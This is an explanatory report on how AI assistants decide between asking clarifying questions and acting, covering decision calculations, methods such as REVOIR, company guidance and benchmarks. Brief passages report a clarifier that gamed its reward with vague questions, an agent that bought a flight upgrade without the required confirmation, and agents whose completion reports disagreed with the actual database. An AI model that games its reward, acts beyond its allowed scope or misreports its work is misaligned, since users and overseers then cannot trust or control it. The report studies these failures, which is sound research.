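Once the manager has answered "the quarter", a 5% chance remains that she wants returned goods left out. A second question that removed this doubt would save 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes. It would take 1 minute of her time, and the harm of another turn would add 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes. The total is 1.6 minutes, so the assistant should stop asking. If it ignored the harm of the extra turn, it would compare 1.5 minutes with 1 and ask. The margin is only six seconds, so slightly different figures would change the result. But an assistant that ignores this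 harm will tend to ask more questions than it should.

Judging one question at a time can also make an assistant stop asking too soon. Suppose it doesn't know which period to cover or whether to leave out returns, each has two equally likely answers, and the summary is useless unless both are right. Acting at once fails 75% of the time and loses 22.5 minutes on average. Each question takes 10 minutes of the busy manager's time, and we assume for simplicity that the extra turns do no other harm. One answer lowers the average loss to 15 minutes, which saves less time than the question takes. Two answers take 20 minutes but remove the whole loss, so asking both questions is better than acting at once. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will miss this and act at once. It could avoid the problem by putting both questions in one message, which would probably take the manager less time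 than two interruptions.

### How REVOIR chooses

REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, applies the rule to ordinary conversation, where nobody supplies a list of what the user might mean. It needs no training and uses a language model for every step. In their test on ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and lists five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores become weights that add up to 1.
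2. It drafts an answer and scores how well that answer would serve each of the five readings. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading the answer, is the value of acting.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each question and each reading, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
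4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting. Otherwise it gives the answer.

After a reply, the process starts again. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can make the mistake just described.

### Letting the user correct a guess

Many users will correct a wrong answer without being asked, and that correction is information too. REVOIR can include it in the value of acting:

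value of acting = R + (1 − w) × (R′ − C)

R is the expected score of the first answer, w is the weight of the likeliest reading, R′ is the expected score after a correction, and C is what the correction costs the user. The term 1 − w is a rough estimate of how likely a correction is. (The full formula averages R′ − C over the readings.)

Suppose the assistant gives the quarter a weight of 0.8. A right summary scores 1, and a wrong one scores 0. A question removes all doubt but lowers the score by 0.05, so asking has an expected score of 0.95. If the user cannot correct the summary, acting has an expected score of 0.8, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct it and a correction also lowers the score by 0.05, acting has an expected score of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, so REVOIR guesses. Asking and guessing score equally when a correction lowers the score by 0.25, five times as much as a question,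 because only one guess in five needs correcting.

This calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake. If the manager noticed only half of the wrong summaries, acting would be worth 0.895 and the assistant should ask. People in the experiments described earlier often accepted faulty work, so an assistant that relies on users to correct it will guess too often unless it accounts for unnoticed mistakes.

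### What REVOIR achieved

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of questions that each have several valid readings. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a word limit for each message in REVOIR, with no penalty for reading or writing below it. The table gives their results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a tight limit (100 words for the assistant, 50 for the user) and a loose one (400 and 200). REIGN is a version of REVOIR that scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason before it acts.

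| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, tight limit | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, loose limit | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, tight limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
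| REVOIR, loose limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions, since its scores are close to ReAct's. Even a model that had seen the right answer and restated it in its own words scored only 0.619. With the tight limit, two questions raised the score by 0.042 over a direct answer, or about 0.02 each, while the next three or four questions under the loose limit added only about 0.004 each. Someone who would give up more than 0.02 of the score to avoid a question would therefore do better with the direct answer than with either limit.

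The possibility of corrections changed REVOIR's behaviour as intended. With the loose limit, questions and corrections together fell from 5.57 to 3.85, while every other method that asked questions needed more. With the tight limit, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24.

With two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than ReAct, which asked very few questions. GPT-5.4-mini also asked very few when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that reasoning models spend the extra effort on improving the answer instead of considering whether to ask.

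The simulated user may have made corrections look more useful than they are. People judged 18 of the answers it had rejected and found 10 satisfactory. Even with the tight limit, REVOIR also used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, four times as many as ReAct, and the scores don't take this into account.

The second test, ADAPT, gives an assistant cooking tasks in a simulated home, such as making an omelet for a user who has not mentioned that they avoid dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the users' hidden preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. When it could also read examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0% for new users, compared with 44% for a model trained for the task, with about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked when it didn't have the examples, so its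 lead over that assistant seems to come from knowing what people tend to want. An assistant that knows how the manager's company usually reports its sales would have a similar advantage.

### Less uncertainty is not always a better result

Many methods choose the question that leaves the assistant least uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, here the spread of probability over the possible answers:

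information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

Entropy doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance the manager wants the quarter and a 20% chance she wants the year, and considers eight fonts equally likely. The entropy is 0.72 bits for the period and 3 bits for the font, so the font question would provide about four times as much information. But the wrong period would waste 30 minutes of her time, while the wrong font would take half a minute to change. Answering the font question would take her a minute and save her less than half a minute on average.

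Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their own method, REVOIR, in which certainty is the only reward and there is no penalty for asking questions. They compare REVOIR with REIGN, which uses information gain; the two methods differ only in how they value a question. Under the loose limit, when the first answer was final, REIGN asked 9.06 questions to REVOIR's 5.57 and scored slightly lower. But when users could correct answers, REIGN's best score was 0.577, compared with 0.569 for REVOIR. The evidence that information gain leads to more questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to worse answers.

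Information gain can still work well if the uncertainty is about something that matters. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the probability that the model gave to the customer's true goal:

reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

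The reward is averaged over the tokens of the written goal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking them to confirm the exchange earned a reward of −0.05, because it added text but no information. Asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65. Because the goal contains only details of the task, this reward measures a question's usefulness much better than general uncertainty does. It still counts every token equally, so a question about a long card number could earn more than one about a single decisive word.

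A trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% (with no clarifier) to 27.3% across five agents and two kinds of task, shop orders and flight bookings. It added only 0.3 steps per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked more than twice as many questions as the trained one, but its success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier.

Deng and colleagues also tested one of the agents with customers who gave the complete request at the start. It succeeded in 18.0% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when the customer revealed details gradually and 17.8% when the trained clarifier helped. Most of this agent's failures therefore had little to do with missing information, and clarification could do little to prevent them. Differences of one or two percentage points are uncertain because the tests had only 115 shop tasks and 50 flight tasks.

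In another test, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions the agent could ask. Average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell at higher ones. The team thinks too many questions fill the transcript with distracting text. The peak is higher than the agent's success rate when given the complete request, so the questions may have helped in ways besides supplying details, perhaps by making the agent recheck its work.

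Early in the project, the clarifier learned to exploit its reward. The simulated customer tended to reveal the next detail in response to any question, so the clarifier kept asking whether there was "any additional information". Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter simulated customer that replies "No, that's all" to vague questions.

### Between asking and guessing

Besides asking a question or guessing silently, an assistant can state its assumption, give more than one version, or start with the parts that are easy to undo.

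Stating the assumption costs the user a few seconds. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, an exact description raised the share of wrong choices that people caught from 22% to 43%. Suppose the manager catches mistakes at the same rates, and a wrong summary that she misses costs 300 minutes because it reaches the board. With the earlier chances of error, the expected costs in minutes are:

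| | No note | With a note of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 48 | 37 |
| Ask first | 18 | 14 |

The note helps in both cases, but it does not replace asking the question. It would help more if she caught more than 43% of mistakes. She probably would, because she can see the whole summary, whereas most people in the experiment could not see the puzzle board.

If the assistant instead writes both the quarterly and the annual summary, the manager loses the time it takes to choose one, plus 1.5 minutes on average from the remaining 5% chance of error. This avoids an extra turn, and it takes less of her time than the question (3.1 minutes) if she can choose in less than 1.6 minutes. With three unclear details that each have two possible readings, the assistant would have to write eight versions to cover every combination.

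Some models already answer an ambiguous question by covering several possible meanings. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed five actors from five productions, Claude Haiku 4.5 named two, and GPT-5.4-mini named only Edmund Gwenn from the 1947 film. With a higher reasoning setting, Gemini's direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. However, the scoring favoured long lists because it did not penalise length. Listing every answer is also more practical for actors' names than for board summaries, because five summaries would take much longer to read.

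The third option is to do less but do it correctly, as Horvitz recommends. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick. Similarly, while an assistant waits for the manager's answer, it could collect the sales figures for the whole year and prepare the page layout, since either version needs both. If she never answers, she can still use that work.

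### When the action cannot be undone

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the assistant has to be before it acts. Suppose the assistant has finished a summary and the next step is to email it to the board. If it sent the wrong summary, the manager would spend eight hours explaining and apologising. Checking with her first takes one minute and catches nearly every mistake. The check is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1/480, or about 0.2%, so an assistant that is 99% sure should still ask.

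The assistant has to ask before it acts. Deng and colleagues describe a customer who wanted to upgrade a flight cabin for up to $600. It was unclear whether this limit applied to the upgrade or to the total price. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked about the budget. The price was within the limit, so the result looked correct, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that customers must confirm a purchase first. The clarifier in their system asks questions only after the agent has acted, which is too late for actions like this. REVOIR's allowance for corrections is also unsuitable here, because a later correction can't undo an action such as sending an email.

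Averages can also understate how much people want to avoid a disaster. A 1% chance of losing 500 minutes has the same average loss as a certain loss of 5 minutes, but the manager may well prefer the certain loss. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that when attitude to risk matters, decision analysts have defined the value of information as the increase in expected utility or as the most a person should pay for the answer. By either definition, a question may be worthwhile to a cautious manager even if it takes more time than it saves on average.

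The assistant can often avoid the problem by leaving the last step to the user. If it saves the email as a draft, the summary may still be wrong, but the manager can fix it before anyone else sees it.

### When the assistant misjudges its own chances

The rule depends on an estimate of how likely a mistake is, and models often estimate this badly. In the first example, suppose the assistant believes its chance of error is 5% when it is really 20%. It will act at once, and the manager will lose 6 minutes on average instead of 3.1. If the assistant instead asks when its chance of error is only 5%, it wastes at most 1.6 minutes. When mistakes have serious consequences, overconfidence does more harm than excessive doubt.

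If a mistake would lose 30 minutes, the assistant only needs to estimate whether its chance of error is above or below about 10%. Records of what managers have wanted in the past would be a better guide than the model's own confidence. LookOut kept learning in a similar way, from which messages led the user to open the calendar.

REVOIR's weights come from a model's rating of how well each reading fits the conversation, so a reading with a weight of 0.8 won't necessarily be right 80% of the time. The model may also leave the user's real intention off its list of five. The weights still add up to 1, so REVOIR can give a wrong reading a high weight and not ask a question.

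Comparing several models does not fully solve this. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has different models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Entropy of 0.45 or more is treated as a sign that the assistant should ask, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. Yang and colleagues point out that some requests with varied answers can be answered under reasonable assumptions, while others get consistent answers even though something essential is missing. If every model assumes that "the sales summary" means the quarter, the entropy is zero, and the manager who wants the year is not asked which period to cover. They therefore have another model judge whether the request is complete, and a further one settle disagreements between that judgment and the entropy.

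### When the user does not know the answer

The example so far assumes that the manager can answer. If she can't, the question uses up a minute and an extra turn without giving the assistant any new information, and the expected time lost rises from 6 minutes to 7.6. With the other figures unchanged, the question is worth asking only if the chance that she can answer is above about 36%. A question about the period probably meets that threshold, but one about database columns probably doesn't.

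She may also give a wrong answer. *CAPTURE* (2026) includes a formal model of this case, in which each question has a fixed cost and each answer has some chance of being wrong. If the assistant simply follows the answer, asking is better only when

chance that the assistant is wrong > chance that the answer is wrong + cost of the question

where the cost is a fraction of the loss from a mistake. In the product search experiment described earlier, users answered 17.3% of questions wrongly. If the manager were that unreliable, asking her would lower the chance of error only from 20% to 17.3%. That would save 0.8 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes her to answer. An assistant can do better by weighing the answer against what it already knows. If it was 90% sure of the quarter and such an unreliable user said "the year", the quarter would still be more likely.

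Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who declined to answer a fifth of its questions, for example by saying "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR didn't account for such replies, but it still had the highest score with both Llama models when the first answer was final. When the user could correct answers, it had the highest score with the larger model and came within 0.004 of REIGN with the smaller one, while asking about half as many questions.

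When a real user replies this way, the assistant's next question is also less likely to get a useful answer. The manager has not decided which period the board should see, so a rough draft of one version may help her more than being asked again.

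## What developers tell assistants and agents to do

The calculations above require estimates of how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be, and a model in the middle of a chat rarely has either. Developers instead give their models instructions in ordinary language, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of theirs. Both companies generally favour answering before asking questions when the model only has to write a reply, and ask for more caution when it can delete files, spend money or send email.

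### OpenAI's rules for unclear requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version told models to state their assumptions and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this among the guidelines, the weakest kind of rule, which a model can set aside if the context suggests it. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), similar advice appears under a *root* rule, the strongest kind, which no user or developer can override. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. It should also assume that people want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

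OpenAI's rule leaves the model to work out what is appropriate, and its examples help more than the rule does. In one, a user types "clean up my desktop", and an assistant that deletes all the files has badly misunderstood the task. OpenAI therefore asks the model to consider which of its actions depend on a guess about what the user wants. Sorting the files into folders would do little harm whatever the user meant, but deleting them would do serious harm under most interpretations. The assistant could therefore start sorting and ask only about deletion.

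In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. In the reply that OpenAI recommends, the assistant offers to show a list of the newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, then asks if that sounds good. The user clearly asked for deletion, so the question mainly guards against the assistant's own mistakes, such as deleting a receipt that looks like an advertisement. Some users would still find the question annoying. The assistant could shorten the delay by compiling the list before it asks, since that changes nothing in the mailbox.

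### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. A new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

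An assistant that remembers past requests can sometimes skip a question. If the sales manager's last four summaries each covered a quarter, the assistant has good reason to assume that the fifth will too, though it could be the annual one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI also tells models not to overgeneralise from a user's history or let it override the details of a request.

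Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar overall. One addition gives the model a reason to check even a perfectly clear request if the person might not endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can raise the concern, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. An assistant that expects the board to want annual figures could mention this to the manager, but it should still write about the quarter if that is what she asked for.

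OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where an explicit instruction from the user can override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he adds that, according to Claude Opus, the move makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

### Claude's instructions for a chat

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, Anthropic tells Claude that when a request leaves out minor details, the person typically wants a reasonable attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask upfront only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such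 as a search or a calendar might answer its question, Claude should try that before asking the user. Once Claude starts a task, it should finish it.

Anthropic's rule is much stricter than weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake. Claude can write a board summary without knowing which period to cover, so under these instructions it should write one. In the earlier example, acting at once was better only when the manager could correct a wrong summary quickly. The rule therefore suits short replies that the user can easily fix better than it suits long documents. Claude might treat the period as more than a minor detail, but Anthropic makes an exception only for requests that Claude cannot answer.

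Looking things up first works for facts but often not for preferences. A calendar entry that reads "Board: third-quarter review" would probably show which period is meant, but a folder of quarterly figures would not.

These instructions apply only to Anthropic's website and apps. A company that builds an assistant on Claude writes its own system prompt and can choose a different rule. Anthropic also updates its prompts, so newer models may have different instructions.

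### Draft first or interview first?

Anthropic gives no figures on what people typically want. In the studies described earlier, a guess was often good enough for users who typed only keywords, but most people discussing their symptoms preferred to answer questions first.

People may disagree partly because an assistant's mistakes take some of them longer to fix than others. Suppose the manager leaves six details open and the assistant guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. All six guesses will be right only 53% of the time, so nearly half of such drafts will contain a mistake. Suppose also that answering six questions would take her 3 minutes and prevent every mistake. If she can fix each wrong detail separately in 2 minutes, she will spend an average of 1.2 minutes on corrections, so she should take the draft. If any wrong detail means starting again and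 losing 30 minutes, she will lose an average of 14 minutes, so she should prefer the interview.

As in the sharded experiments, whether to ask or act depends on whether each detail affects the whole result. Someone who wants a paragraph polished can reasonably ask for a draft at once, but answering questions first makes more sense for a database design.

A user who wants the assistant to ask questions first can say, "Ask me whatever you need to know before you start." OpenAI describes its advice against trivial questions as a default, so an explicit request should override it. Claude may also need to be asked to put its questions in one list, because Anthropic tells it to avoid asking more than one question per reply in general conversation. That guidance keeps a casual chat from feeling like a form, but it would spread six questions over six turns.

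### Agreeing on the job before it starts

In September 2025, OpenAI added separate rules for agents that work alone for a long time. Its *Model Release Notes* link these rules to the release of ChatGPT Agent. The agent and the user must share a clear understanding of the agent's *scope of autonomy*, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. If the agent can't finish within that scope, or if a wider one would give much better results, it must ask for approval. It may not step outside the scope on its own, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

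In OpenAI's example, a user wants an agent to plan and book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent lists what it is about to do, including several details the user never mentioned, such as a preference for non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It then asks for corrections.

Listing guesses for the user to correct is quicker than an interview because the user only has to respond to the wrong ones. But users may skim the list and accept a wrong guess. In the puzzle experiment, exact descriptions often failed to prevent this. An agent would do better to ask directly about an item such as the budget when it has little information and a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

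Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a similar feature in Claude Code called Plan Mode. Claude presents its whole plan, which the user can edit, and does nothing until the user approves it. When Claude instead asks permission for each action, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests on tasks with dozens of actions. OpenAI gives much the same reason for avoiding repeated confirmations.

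A plan helps only if it includes the assumption that might be wrong. The manager would readily approve "collect the sales figures, then write the summary", even though it doesn't specify the period. If the plan included "collect the figures for July to September", she could correct a wrong period in a few seconds.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in March 2026, can show a plan and start working without waiting for approval. According to OpenAI, the user can redirect the model while it works, which saves a turn. However, the user has to be watching to catch a wrong assumption, and any work already based on it is lost. That loss is small for an answer that takes a minute, but waiting for approval is safer when an agent is booking flights.

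### Pausing midway or keeping a log

An agent can't ask every question at the start, because some problems appear only during the work. In an example from Anthropic, Claude is submitting receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit or what other rules apply, so it might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive.

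Even so, the question may be unnecessary. If Claude already has access to the drive, reading the policy does no harm, and under the chat instructions it should look such things up before asking. Claude would have a better reason to pause after reading the policy, if it allowed an exception and only the traveller knew whether it applied. Anthropic itself distinguishes between gaps that an agent can fill by research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

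To teach Claude the difference, Anthropic puts it in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. It published this account a week before the date on the chat prompt, where it told Claude to make an attempt. The training and the prompt are consistent if chats only produce text and agents take actions. But in the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that when someone asks it to send a message, writing a draft does not complete the task, and that it should first look for a connected tool that can send it. A chat about the sales summary can therefore end with an email to the board. Whether the manager can review the email before it is sent may depend on her settings, since Anthropic lets users decide for each kind of action whether Claude can always take it, needs approval, or can't take it.

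When the user has gone home, the agent can write down each assumption and carry on. OpenAI recommends that agents document what they have done and how to reverse it. The manager can then check a short list of assumptions in the morning before she reads the report. This works well if each assumption affects only one part of the report, such as the order of the regions. If the agent started by assuming the wrong period, the list helps her find the mistake sooner, but the agent still has to redo most of the work.

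### How often coding agents stop and people step in

Neither company expects its models to follow these instructions every time. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do, and acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully meet it. Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but the document includes a similar warning.

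The best evidence on what an agent does in practice comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Claude stopped to offer a choice of approaches or clarify a vague request, but it also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21% of stops), to request passwords or access (12%), and to get approval for an action (11%). So only about half of its stops were about what the user wanted. Claude could probably have made many of the access requests at the start, since an agent can often tell from the task which systems it will need.

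Timing mattered little for most of the work because it was short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user usually lost less than a minute when Claude guessed wrong. In early January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. In a turn that long, a wrong assumption discovered halfway through wastes over 20 minutes.

Newer users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, users switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems likely, partly because someone who approves every action can reject a bad one without interrupting. But people who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed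 from other users from the start, and they may bring harder tasks.

Users interrupted Claude only slightly more on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude's questions increased much more. Anthropic presents this as a sign that its training works, but the effect of the training is hard to judge without a comparison to a model that lacked it. Any agent has more to ask about on complex tasks, and Plan Mode may account for some of the times Claude stopped to ask.

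The study also suggests that asking before every irreversible action would take little of people's time. Among nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure relies on Claude's own labels. Nearly half of the actions were also in software engineering, where people can undo most changes, so an agent that handles a sales manager's correspondence would have to ask more often.

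## How to test a clarify-or-act policy

Anthropic's logs show how often Claude Code stopped to ask but can't show whether it asked at the right moments. To test that, researchers need requests whose missing details they know in advance and a way to score the finished work.

### What to measure

Suppose a developer tries three assistants on 100 requests for a sales summary. Sixty of the requests are complete and 40 leave out the period. One assistant never asks, one always asks a question first, and one asks only when it thinks something is missing. These results are invented:

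| | Never asks | Always asks | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right summaries, out of 100 | 77 | 91 | 89 |
| Needless questions, out of 60 complete requests | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Missed questions, out of 40 incomplete requests | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Users' time lost, in minutes | 230 | 190 | 146 |

A developer could make always asking look best by publishing only the row for right summaries, or make never asking look best by publishing only the row for needless questions. The last row counts 1 minute for each question and 10 for each wrong summary, and by that measure asking selectively loses the least time. But if a wrong summary took only 2 minutes to fix, never asking would lose the least (46 minutes, compared with 58 for asking selectively and 118 for always asking). Developers should therefore publish the separate counts, so that readers can apply their own time estimates.

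Both extremes turned up in a test of coding agents. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 software problems, had a model write a vaguer summary of each, and gave agents one version or the other at random. When the instructions strongly encouraged questions, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 94% of the vague problems but also about 93% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama told the two kinds of problem apart with 52% accuracy and Qwen with 50%, which is about chance, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89%.

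If the test had left out the complete problems, Llama would have looked like the best of the three. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, also found that methods that ask about similar shares of vague requests can differ a lot in accuracy when the test includes clear requests too.

A success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are, since a wrong heading and a deleted database each count as one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses 69 families of tasks based on incidents in software operations. Within each family, the safe action stays the same, while the request varies in how clear it is, how precisely it names its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The scoring separates acting on the wrong target from doing more than the user wanted. It also separates asking from refusing, postponing the task and returning nothing, because only asking helps to move the task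 forward, though none of the four changes the system. Agents should be more willing to ask when the stakes are higher, but signs that a mistake would do wide damage had only a weak effect on them.

A test should score the finished work rather than the agent's report of it. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft test that grades the records an agent leaves behind and repeats each task twenty times.

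Repeating each test matters because an agent may ask about a request in one run and guess in the next. Researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs has a pass@3 of 99%, but its chance of succeeding three times in a row is only 51%. Even at 95% per run, the chance of twenty successes in a row is only 36%. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that all the models it covers have a substantial gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. The manager sends her request once, so the average success rate per run is closer to what she will experience than pass@3.

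### Four versions of the same request

A fair test gives the same model the same incomplete requests under different rules, and adds the complete request as a reference point:

1. **Act now.** The assistant does the task without asking.
2. **Ask once.** It asks one question, reads the answer and does the task.
3. **Ask until confident.** It asks as many questions as it wants before it starts.
4. **Complete request.** It gets every detail in the first message.

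The gap between the first and last conditions shows how much the missing details matter. If it is small, there is little for any question to gain. The middle two show how much of the gap questions can close:

share recovered = (score with asking − score acting now) / (score with complete request − score acting now)

Suppose the assistant scores 50% when it acts without asking, 80% when it asks and 90% when it has the complete request. Asking then recovers 75% of the gap between 50% and 90%. Researchers sometimes divide the score with asking by the score with the complete request, which gives 89% here. This figure is higher because it includes what the assistant can score without asking, and an assistant that never asked would still get 56%.

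Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran three of these conditions: the vague problem with no questions allowed, the vague problem with compulsory questions, and the complete problem. All six models did better when they asked questions, but still worse than with the complete problem. When asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the complete problem and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%, though these figures include problems the models could have solved without asking.

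The comparison has a flaw that other tests could easily repeat. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, information missing from the complete request, so an agent could learn more by asking than by reading that request. Few agents took advantage of this, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the problems where it obtained the file locations and 37.9% of the others. A simulated user should know only what the complete request contains, or perhaps a little less, because real users can't answer everything.

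Testers should also run complete requests through the two asking conditions and count any question about them as an error. *AM-Bench* pairs each incomplete task with runs of the same system on the complete version. If an agent asks questions in 40% of the incomplete tasks and 35% of the complete ones, the missing details explain very little of its asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that most tests end as soon as the assistant acts, so a wrong guess is final. In a chat, the user can correct it. Running each condition with and without corrections would show how much of the benefit of asking remains when a guess is easy to correct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant predicts how users will reply, and they did not let it make those predictions with the simulated user they tested it on. Other researchers should do the same, because sharing the simulator would make the test replies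 easier to predict.

### Benchmarks with missing information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each. One database task, for example, involves counting "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent can put questions to a tool that stands in for a colleague. If the question is about one of the gaps, the tool returns the missing detail, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The score for asking, *Ask-F1*, combines two shares:

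precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Ask-F1 counts every gap equally, so it doesn't measure whether an agent asks about the most important gaps first. This matters little in this benchmark, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass.

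Many of the gaps appear only after the model starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A test that only checks whether a model asks a question right after reading the request would miss most of the gaps that appear later.

When Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* launched in April 2026, the four models tested solved 75 to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, and 4 to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and Grok 4.7 at 76.00. These scores have no label, but they are probably percentages of tasks solved, because most of them match a whole number of tasks out of 300. Part of the rise may come from changes to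 the test, since Claude Opus 4.6's score has gone from 24 to 38.33, but the best score is still about twice that higher figure.

For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, so the benchmark does not show whether these models also guess when they should. In ordinary work a guess is often right, and an agent trained on this benchmark might ask the manager about the period even when nine managers in ten mean the quarter.

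The result also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On Scale's standard harness, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score about the same (39.67 and 41.67). In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the same two models in their makers' own coding products, Codex and Claude Code, where they solved only 7% and 3% of the tasks. Strong instructions to ask and a separate tool for asking raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. Claude Code gained more from a rule against working out the answer from existing code. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how a product built on it will perform, and a developer should test the product.

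*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents ask about what matters. Its 43 tasks involve planning, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The user knows some facts that would change the best plan and other, similarly worded facts that would not, and optimisation software determines which are which. By the rule given earlier, the agent gains nothing by asking about the second kind. The four models tested uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than random ones at finding the facts that mattered. When facts were missing, 58 to 98% of the models' first plans were unworkable, compared with 5 to 28% when they had every fact from the start.

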